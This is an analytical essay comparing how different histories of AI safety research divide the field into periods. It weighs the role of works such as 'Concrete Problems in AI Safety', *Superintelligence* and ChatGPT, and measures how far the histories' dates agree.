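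Krueger calls his next period, which starts in 2016, the "Respectful Response" era. He credits the new non-profit OpenAI, the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and the first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine learning conference. By then, Bengio had come to think the concern was valid and worth a few people's time, though not urgent. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, was still comparing it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

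The respect was fairly shallow. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they said that was cool and described their own work on, say, computer vision. He felt they were politely changing the subject, as people do with a member of a cult. "Concrete Problems" may have encouraged this polite indifference. Amodei and colleagues had deliberately avoided scenarios involving superintelligence, so a researcher could welcome their experiments without sharing Krueger's fear.

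The same paper therefore marks three different changes. For a historian of method, it made experiments central. For Ngo, it was an early step towards practical work at AI companies, and for Krueger, it made AI safety acceptable to work on. This acceptance did not begin suddenly in 2016, since Krueger had already written in the 2015 email thread that the subject was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field".

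Stuart Russell's public statements make the date even less certain. In his first instalment, Krueger placed them within about a year of *Superintelligence*. He corrected this in the second, because Russell had raised the risk on a panel at an international AI conference in 2013. Russell also wrote an article about the risk with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark in April 2014, a few months before the book appeared.

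Krueger thinks this should have been a turning point, because people could no longer say that no serious AI researcher was worried. But people around him dismissed Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning. Krueger's history has no boundary in 2013 because his colleagues took so little notice, though a history based on who gave the warnings would have one.

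Krueger titled the instalment on his third period "the LLM era", after large language models, and he introduces the change as technological instead of cultural. His criterion can still be reception, because he thinks the models showed the whole AI community that the problems were real. If Ngo is right that alignment researchers helped to build the leading language models, they also helped to produce the evidence that finally persuaded Krueger's colleagues.

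The memoir's first instalment looks ahead to a statement about extinction that Krueger initiated and leading AI experts signed. According to For Humanity, a podcast that interviewed him, he had a role in the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023. Timelines Wiki leaves that statement out. The signatures were an obvious ending for someone who remembered being mocked ten years earlier, but a compiler mainly listing organizations and products could easily miss them.

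### Going mainstream more than once

Krueger writes that concern about extinction finally seems to be going mainstream, but adds that it has "felt this way before". He first thought so around 2016, was disappointed, and says the pattern would repeat.

Other histories give Krueger incidental support, because they date the mainstreaming of AI risk differently. Muehlhauser's 2012 history has a section called "AI Risk Goes Mainstream" that covers the years up to 2010. Mainstreaming begins in 2013 on Timelines Wiki, and the "Mainstream Era" begins in 2020 on the Longterm Wiki. These histories concern different audiences, but Krueger followed only machine learning researchers, who seemed to be persuaded in 2016 and then seemed to be persuaded again later.

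This probably happens because people notice changes in support for an idea more easily than the overall level of support. When almost nobody takes an idea seriously, a single workshop feels like a breakthrough. A few years later, workshops are normal and only something larger feels like a breakthrough, though most researchers are still uninterested. Machine learning was also growing quickly, so many of the researchers Krueger met later would have missed the earlier arguments.

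A boundary between periods has to separate the time before it from the time after, so a recurring experience makes a poor one. A measured threshold would work better. For example, if someone had asked machine learning researchers the same question every year, a historian could pick the year in which half of them called extinction a serious risk. Krueger's evidence consists of conversations and emails, which can show a change of tone but not how common it was.

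Public statements are also an imperfect guide to what researchers believed. In a comment under *What just happened?*, someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalls that researchers facing questions about existential risk were advised to say that such alarmism came from science fiction and that the company's AI would be safe by design. The commenter says it took months of internal argument to change this advice. Some apparent dismissal in those years may have been caution about publicity, and some later openness may reflect a new communications policy more than a change of mind.

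### Where the two authors stood

Krueger spent the 2010s mainly among academics, so his evidence is what people said to him. He could tell when they stopped laughing, but he did not see directly how companies chose their projects. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, so he can describe arguments that never appeared in print. For example, Jan Leike told DeepMind's safety team in 2019 that advanced AI might be about six years away, and Ngo thinks almost nobody else there agreed.

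For earlier years Ngo relies on what other people wrote down, which affects who becomes important in the history. Christiano is the central figure of the prosaic phase partly because he published his reasoning in detail. Ngo says Amodei was one of the main people behind the new approach but wrote little about it publicly, and that his long document from around 2018 on the power of computing was never published. A historian who had that document might describe the same years as the beginning of scaling and give Christiano a smaller part.

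Both authors found that records differed from their memories or assumptions. Ngo reread an old post criticizing the field's closeness to AI companies and found that he had voted strongly against it. He had also written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size. Commenters told him that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo admitted that he had inferred Amodei's view from Amodei's role as senior author and withdrew the claim.

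Written histories can be wrong too. Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, includes Christiano among those who favoured aggressive scaling at OpenAI, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

Neither kind of evidence captures decisions not to act. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, says that in early 2023 its members discussed giving language models space to write out their reasoning and building software around the models to let them act as agents. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group wrote nothing about them and continued its theoretical work. If it had published the ideas, they might now appear in a timeline as an advance. Ngo's history of strategy could include such decisions, but only those that someone later mentions.

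## The same events and works under every scheme

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" opens a new period in Krueger's history, and Ngo counts it among the events that moved alignment research towards deep learning. Burden and colleagues describe the same turn to experiments without mentioning the paper, though they cite other work by three of its authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano.

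The table shows where four histories, each reaching back to the nineteenth century or earlier, place ten works and events. "Boundary" means the writer begins or ends a period with the item. "Inside" means the item falls within one of the field's periods, and "prehistory" means it comes before the field begins. "Later" means the item came after the writer finished. Muehlhauser's "Early history" counts as prehistory because the people in it mostly appear as isolated forerunners. The rows for machine ethics and system safety cover the lines of work that Mitchell Waldrop and Nancy Leveson represent.

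| Work or event | Muehlhauser (2012) | Beard and Torres (2020) | Burden and colleagues (2023) | Timelines Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good on the ultraintelligent machine, 1965 | Prehistory | Prehistory | Inside | Inside |
| Machine ethics (Waldrop, 1987) | Inside | Absent | Absent | Inside |
| System-safety engineering (Leveson, 1995) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 | Inside | Prehistory by date, in a note only | Inside | Inside |
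| Omohundro, "The Basic AI Drives", 2008 | Inside, by date | Absent | Inside | Inside |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Later | Absent | Between two eras | Absent |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Later | Inside | Boundary | Inside |
| "Concrete Problems", 2016 | Later | Absent | Absent | Inside |
| InstructGPT, January 2022 | Later | Later | Absent | Absent |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Later | Later | Absent | Boundary |

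Only two of the forty cells contain a boundary, and they are in different rows. Good's article comes early in all four histories, but two count it as part of the field and two place it before the field begins. Leveson's work is marked "absent" in all four, and no other row has the same mark in every column.

### The items that move most

The role of "Concrete Problems" varies the most between schemes, from not appearing at all to marking the boundary between two periods. Beard and Torres had no need to include it, because it didn't change anyone's values. Its absence from Burden and colleagues' chapter is harder to explain, given the examples they chose for their experimental era. Besides *AI Safety Gridworlds*, they use OpenAI's Safety Gym, in which a simulated robot has to avoid hazards, and SafeLife, which measures side effects. The 2016 paper had called for experiments on both kinds of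 problem.

The wiki starts a period with ChatGPT and doesn't list InstructGPT, its close predecessor. A history of training methods would instead start the period with InstructGPT, or with the research on human feedback that led to it, and would treat ChatGPT as a product that used an existing technique. Ngo's history comes closest to this, because he puts both systems in one phase and gives much of his attention to what came before ChatGPT.

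*Creating Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's 2001 plan for an AI whose main goal is to become more benevolent, and which treats what it observes as evidence about what benevolence is. Burden and colleagues count it among the texts that open the era of formal work, even though Yudkowsky has since called most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete. In Beard and Torres's scheme, the field begins with Bostrom's 2002 paper, so *Creating Friendly AI* belongs to its prehistory. Bostrom's paper describes the danger that a machine will mistake a step towards its goal for the goal itself. Beard and Torres mention *Creating Friendly AI* only in a note, which says that Yudkowsky already had a name for this danger, "subgoal stomp".

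Burden and colleagues place Omohundro's argument about self-preservation and resources after 2000 because of its date, while Case places it before 2000 because of the kind of machine it fits.

Timelines Wiki says *Superintelligence* had a "tremendous impact" on the status of AI safety concerns, but doesn't start a period with it. A writer can consider an event very important without making it a boundary, especially when another boundary is only a year away.

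AlexNet is not a boundary in any of the four schemes, but it is very important in *Diary of a Doomer*. Krueger went into machine learning because he saw a chance to "catch the wave" that AlexNet had started in 2012. That year is an obvious starting point for someone who entered the field that way.

### How far the dates agree

Two writers can choose the same year without choosing the same event, so it is worth comparing the dates separately. A simple measure is the share of one scheme's boundaries that another scheme matches to within a year:

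A(X, Y) = m / n

Here n is the number of boundaries in scheme X, and m is the number of those within one year of a boundary in scheme Y.

Burden and colleagues place boundaries at 2000 and 2014, and Timelines Wiki places them at 1950, 2000, 2013 and 2022. Counting 2013 as a match for 2014, the wiki matches both of Burden and colleagues' boundaries (2/2, or 100%), while they match only two of the wiki's four (2/4, or 50%). Both shares matter because a scheme with many boundaries easily matches others, and one with a break every three years would match every possible date.

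The next table compares five schemes with the wiki. For each scheme, the last column leaves out wiki boundaries dated after the scheme was published.

| Scheme | Boundaries | Share the wiki matches | Share of the wiki's boundaries it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser | 1993 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Beard and Torres | 2002, 2009, 2018 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Burden and colleagues | 2000, 2014 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
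| Case | 2000 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 4 |
| Longterm Wiki | 2000, 2012, 2020 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

Ngo gives no exact dates for his phases, so the measure can't cover them. Some of the scores in the table also depend on small choices. Beard and Torres don't date the start of their systems wave. The table uses 2018, when a Cambridge group published one of the wave's main papers. But Beard and Torres also give an early example from 2014, when Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh combined research on existential risk with the idea of "planetary boundaries", limits on how far people can safely change the Earth's systems. If the table used 2014, Beard and Torres would match the wiki once instead of never.

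The perfect score for Burden and colleagues also depends on how one break is dated. Their third era begins "shortly after" *Superintelligence*, which came out in July 2014. If that means the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, the break is two years from Timelines Wiki's 2013, and the shares fall to 1/2 and 1/4. Under the one-year limit, Timelines Wiki's 2013 matches both the Longterm Wiki's 2012 and Burden and colleagues' 2014, but 2012 and 2014 don't match each other.

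Some agreement would happen by chance. If someone placed two boundaries at random between 1990 and 2022, each would have a 24% chance of falling within a year of one of the wiki's boundaries (2000, 2013 and 2022), because eight of the 33 years are that close. Both would match about 6% of the time. So the agreement between Burden and colleagues and the wiki is probably more than luck. The comparison is rough, because historians don't pick dates at random and rarely put a break in a quiet year.

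Four of the six schemes use the year 2000, more than any other year, but for different reasons. Burden and colleagues use it to mark more rigorous reasoning, the wiki's compilers to mark the first organizations, and Case to mark the change from logic to intuition in AI. The founding of the Singularity Institute connects the first two reasons but is unrelated to Case's. The schemes probably also favor 2000 because it is a round number. Burden and colleagues write of "the turn of the millennium", and Case admits that the date is a simplification.

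Dates can also match by accident. Burden and colleagues place a break in 2014, marked by Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The large-scale era that Sevilla and colleagues found in computing power starts in late 2015 with AlphaGo, a program that played Go.

### Shared sources

The agreement among these writers is weaker evidence because they didn't work independently. In a note, Beard and Torres refer readers to Timelines Wiki for a "comprehensive record" of when people first described different AI catastrophes. Beard also co-edited the book that contains Burden and colleagues' chapter.

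The wiki evidently draws on Muehlhauser's timeline in turn. Six of its entries, dated from 1863 to 1977, share a single footnote, and all six works are in Muehlhauser's timeline, including some obscure ones such as Ryan's novel about a computer worm. Both lists also quote the same phrase from Cade's 1966 book, though the wiki lists him as Cecil Maxwell, without his surname.

Julius Lukasiewicz published a short article called "The Ignorance Explosion" in 1974 in *Leonardo*, a journal of art and science. It appears in Muehlhauser's timeline, on Timelines Wiki and in Burden and colleagues' chapter. It seems more likely that the article passed from one list to the next than that three people found it separately. Several histories may include the same little-known work only because one person once found it.

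The borrowing was limited. Beard and Torres consulted the wiki but didn't use its date for the founding of the Singularity Institute, so they can't have checked everything against it. More importantly, nobody in the table copied Muehlhauser's main break. He starts the modern era with Vinge's 1993 essay, while Burden and colleagues and the wiki's compilers place it among several works near the end of an earlier period. Later writers took his examples but divided them differently, so shared boundaries are somewhat better evidence than shared contents, though still not independent evidence.

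### Machine ethics

In 1987 the science writer Mitchell Waldrop argued in *AI Magazine* that intelligent machines would embody values and purposes whether or not their programmers meant them to, so people should think explicitly about what those values were. He called for "a theory and practice of machine ethics" modeled on the laws that govern Asimov's fictional robots.

Machine ethics became a recognizable field at a symposium in 2005. In 2008 Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published *Moral Machines*, which Oxford University Press advertised as the first book on building artificial moral agents. Timelines Wiki has entries for Waldrop, the symposium and the book, but none of them appears in its summary of the five periods. Muehlhauser gave the subject one paragraph. Yet Waldrop's worry about values that nobody deliberately chose is close to what people now call the alignment problem.

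Leaving out machine ethicists makes sense if the criterion is concern about extinction, because they mostly wrote about less powerful machines. A history of how people decide which values a machine should follow would make them central. It could begin with Asimov's fictional laws of 1942 and then turn to academic proposals from 1987 onwards. Its next period could start when companies wrote down principles for AI systems that the public used.

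*AI Safety Part I* (Stamos, 2026), a set of lecture slides for a Stanford course, describes two such documents. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks safety above the company's other guidelines, which rank above instructions from developers and users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude draws partly on the United Nations' declaration of human rights. Anthropic uses it in training. The model writes several answers, another AI scores them against the principles, and the scores replace some human judgments. This is much closer to what Waldrop asked for than anything that existed in 1987. In a history of machine ethics, the first constitution of this kind might well be a more important event than the release of ChatGPT.

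### System-safety engineering

All four histories leave out system safety engineering, Leveson's subject. System-safety engineers look for hazards in a whole system, including the people who run it and the equipment around it, because parts that each work as designed can still cause an accident together. *Historical Roots (1950–2015)* traces two current practices to this work. One is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The other is defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that one failure isn't enough to cause harm.

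The distinction between a system and its parts matters for AI models. Stamos compares closed models, which people can use only through a company's servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company can train both kinds to refuse dangerous requests. With a closed model, it can also filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious use and limit how many requests each person makes. If someone finds a way past the model's training, the company can fix the problem for everyone at once. An open-weight model's only safeguard is its training, which people can remove in minutes on an ordinary graphics chip. The same network could therefore be reasonably safe in one system and unsafe in another, and studying the network alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

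If periods were defined by how people protect the systems they put into use, this line of work would become central and *Superintelligence* would lose most of its importance. ChatGPT's release would be a boundary in that history too, because a chatbot with millions of users creates hazards that a laboratory model doesn't. Another could be May 2025, when Anthropic first turned on its stricter "ASL-3" protections, for the model Claude Opus 4.

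Timelines Wiki includes some of this thinking, even though it omits Leveson. In 2018 Jason Matheny, then at IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, said he worried less about Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, than about "really badly engineered systems" that were open to error or attack. The next year he became the first head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. By the wiki's record, one of the largest grants in the field went to this center, so it went to an organization whose leader had an engineer's idea of safety.

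A broad definition of AI safety, like the one in *What Is AI Safety?*, would include both machine ethics and system safety. But "all efforts to prevent harm" only determines what belongs in the field, so a historian would still have to decide what kind of change begins a new period.

### Whether the last era belongs to the writer

Three of the histories end with the kind of work their authors did. The last turning point in Muehlhauser's history is when he became head of the Singularity Institute in 2011. Burden and colleagues, writing in a book from a Cambridge research centre, end with an academic discipline. Beard and Torres say that they "see themselves squarely within the most recent paradigm".

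This suggests a general rule that writers define the last period by their own group's approach and present it as an improvement. That is a stronger claim than the trivial one that the last period includes the writer's own time. Because the rule comes from these three histories, a fair test has to use others.

Writers who describe the field's history as progress tend to put their own group last. Ngo is an exception. He joined OpenAI during the last phase of his scheme, the pragmatic one, but he thinks the field went wrong in that phase, and the research he now favours goes back to the agent foundations of the first. His sympathies still affect the scheme, but the work he favours comes first because he is describing a decline.

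Timelines Wiki is a clearer counterexample. Its last period is about chatbots, the companies competing to build them and the governments that responded, and the compilers belonged to neither group. They did include their own AI Watch, a database of people and organizations on Issa Rice's website, which has an entry in October 2017 and a place in that year's highlights. But it falls in the middle of a long period, not at a boundary. This may be because people who compile hundreds of short entries have less of a story to tell about themselves.

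Krueger partly fits the pattern, because his last period is when other researchers came to agree with him. He says less about his own work than about their reactions to it.

So the rule works best for people who tell a story of progress that includes their own institution. Even for them, the cause could run the other way, because members of new groups may be more likely to write histories at all. A new group needs a history more than an old one does, since it has to explain how it differs from what came before.

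Where a history starts may reflect who wrote it more than where it ends does. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) follows the people who tried to avert nuclear war, environmental breakdown and dangerous technologies over the previous 75 years, so it starts in about 1948. That is more than half a century before the 2002 paper with which Beard and Torres begin the field. Rachel Bronson was then president of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project founded in 1945. Beard and Torres had put those scientists in the field's prehistory.

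Beard co-wrote both histories, so the change of co-author is one plausible reason for the earlier start. The purpose had also changed. Beard and Bronson were writing partly for politicians and activists, who may care more about people who averted disasters than about when an academic field acquired its definitions.

### Parallel threads

A historian can follow several lines of work side by side instead of choosing a single sequence. *Historical Roots (1950–2015)* follows one line on controlling and aligning machines, from Wiener and Good, one on system safety, from Leveson, and one on philosophy and existential risk, from Omohundro and Bostrom. All three lead to "Concrete Problems" in 2016.

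This arrangement lets a historian include Leveson without showing that she influenced Bostrom, and avoid deciding whether the field began in 1960, 1995 or 2008. It also allows for a change in one thread that has no implications for the others.

The 2016 paper is less convincing as a meeting point, because its five problems mostly concern how a robot learns and behaves. An engineer in Leveson's tradition would also ask who installed the robot, who can stop it and what happens when the person in charge is away. The system-safety thread seems to continue alongside the paper more than it joins it. To show that two threads meet, a historian needs evidence that people in one read the work of people in the other or worked with them.

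A companion page on the same website, *The AI Safety & Security Landscape*, continues the history to the present and describes its eras as "threads, not a strict partition". Its dates look more like a sequence:

| Era | Dates |
|---|---|
| Foundations and theory | Before 2015 |
| Adversarial machine learning and security | 2014 to 2019 |
| Alignment | 2019 to 2022 |
| Interpretability | 2022 to 2024 |
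| Scalable oversight | 2023 to 2025 |
| AI agents | 2025 onwards |

Most of these eras barely overlap. In the table, security ends in 2019, but the page lists attacks that trick language models under interpretability, defences against such attacks under oversight, and the weaknesses of AI agents under the last era. Security research never stopped, and a thread covering all of it would run from 2014 to the present. The dates seem to show when each subject was newest rather than when people worked on it.

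Someone also has to choose the threads. Stamos divides the people who use the term "AI safety" into four communities, which work on alignment, fairness, attacks against AI systems, and "trust and safety" (limiting abuse on online platforms). Only alignment clearly matches one of the three threads in *Historical Roots*. Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, teaches trust and safety, and he writes that its practitioners have decades of experience with problems that AI safety researchers are "just discovering". He may be right, but his remark also shows that the writer's own position still influences a history organized by threads. A history with enough threads to satisfy everyone would be long and would give readers no short name for any period.

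### Overlapping waves

Dividing the history into waves keeps a rough order in time but allows an older approach to continue after a newer one arrives. This suits a field in which many people change their minds slowly or not at all. For example, nobody has to put MIRI's mathematicians in an era whose methods they didn't share. Overlapping waves can also include people who belong to more than one approach.

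But waves are hard to prove wrong. If a wave can begin with one early paper and never has to end, almost any later work is compatible with the scheme. For example, a historian can treat Baum and Handoh's 2014 paper as an early sign of the systems wave or as an isolated exception to the longtermist one, depending on when they want the new wave to start.

Beard and Torres roughly estimate the longtermists' share of the field at the time they wrote. Making the same estimate for every year, using a sample of publications sorted by fixed rules, would show each wave's rise and fall. A historian could then date a wave from the year it passed, say, a tenth of the field's publications. That threshold would be arbitrary, but readers could see how a different one would change the dates.

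### Separate periods for ideas, organizations and public attention

Another approach is to write several short chronologies, each with one criterion. With the events that appear in the schemes above, they might look like this:

| Criterion | Possible breaks |
|---|---|
| Ideas and methods | 1965, Good's intelligence explosion; 2016, experiments on learning systems |
| Organizations | 2000, the Singularity Institute; 2015–2016, OpenAI and university centres; 2023, government institutes |
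| Public attention | 2014, *Superintelligence* and the warnings that followed; 2022, ChatGPT |

This removes much of the disagreement about single events. ChatGPT is a boundary for public attention but not for methods, and neither has to be treated as the real division. The gaps between rows also become visible. An organization was founded 35 years after Good's idea, and wide public attention came 14 years after that. In the 2020s the order changed, and governments set up institutes within about a year of ChatGPT's release.

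Readers do have to remember three lists instead of one, and they can miss causes that link one list to another. OpenAI, for example, is an organization, but its researchers also changed the methods and then drew the attention. Someone would still have to write an account connecting the lists. "Ideas and methods" may also need to be split, since Beard and Torres show that people can change their values without changing how they work.

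Each list also needs its own evidence. Timelines Wiki, which labels its entries by type, has two about organizations for 2000 to 2009, five for 2010 to 2012 and 23 for 2013 to 2022, or about 0.2, 1.7 and 2.3 a year. The biggest jump comes in 2010, three years before the wiki's boundary. But three of the five entries for 2010 to 2012 are DeepMind, Google Brain and Vicarious, which were set up mainly to build AI. DeepMind is hard to classify because its co-founder Shane Legg had earlier won a prize from the Singularity Institute and the company later hired safety researchers. Without these three entries, the jump in 2010 mostly disappears.
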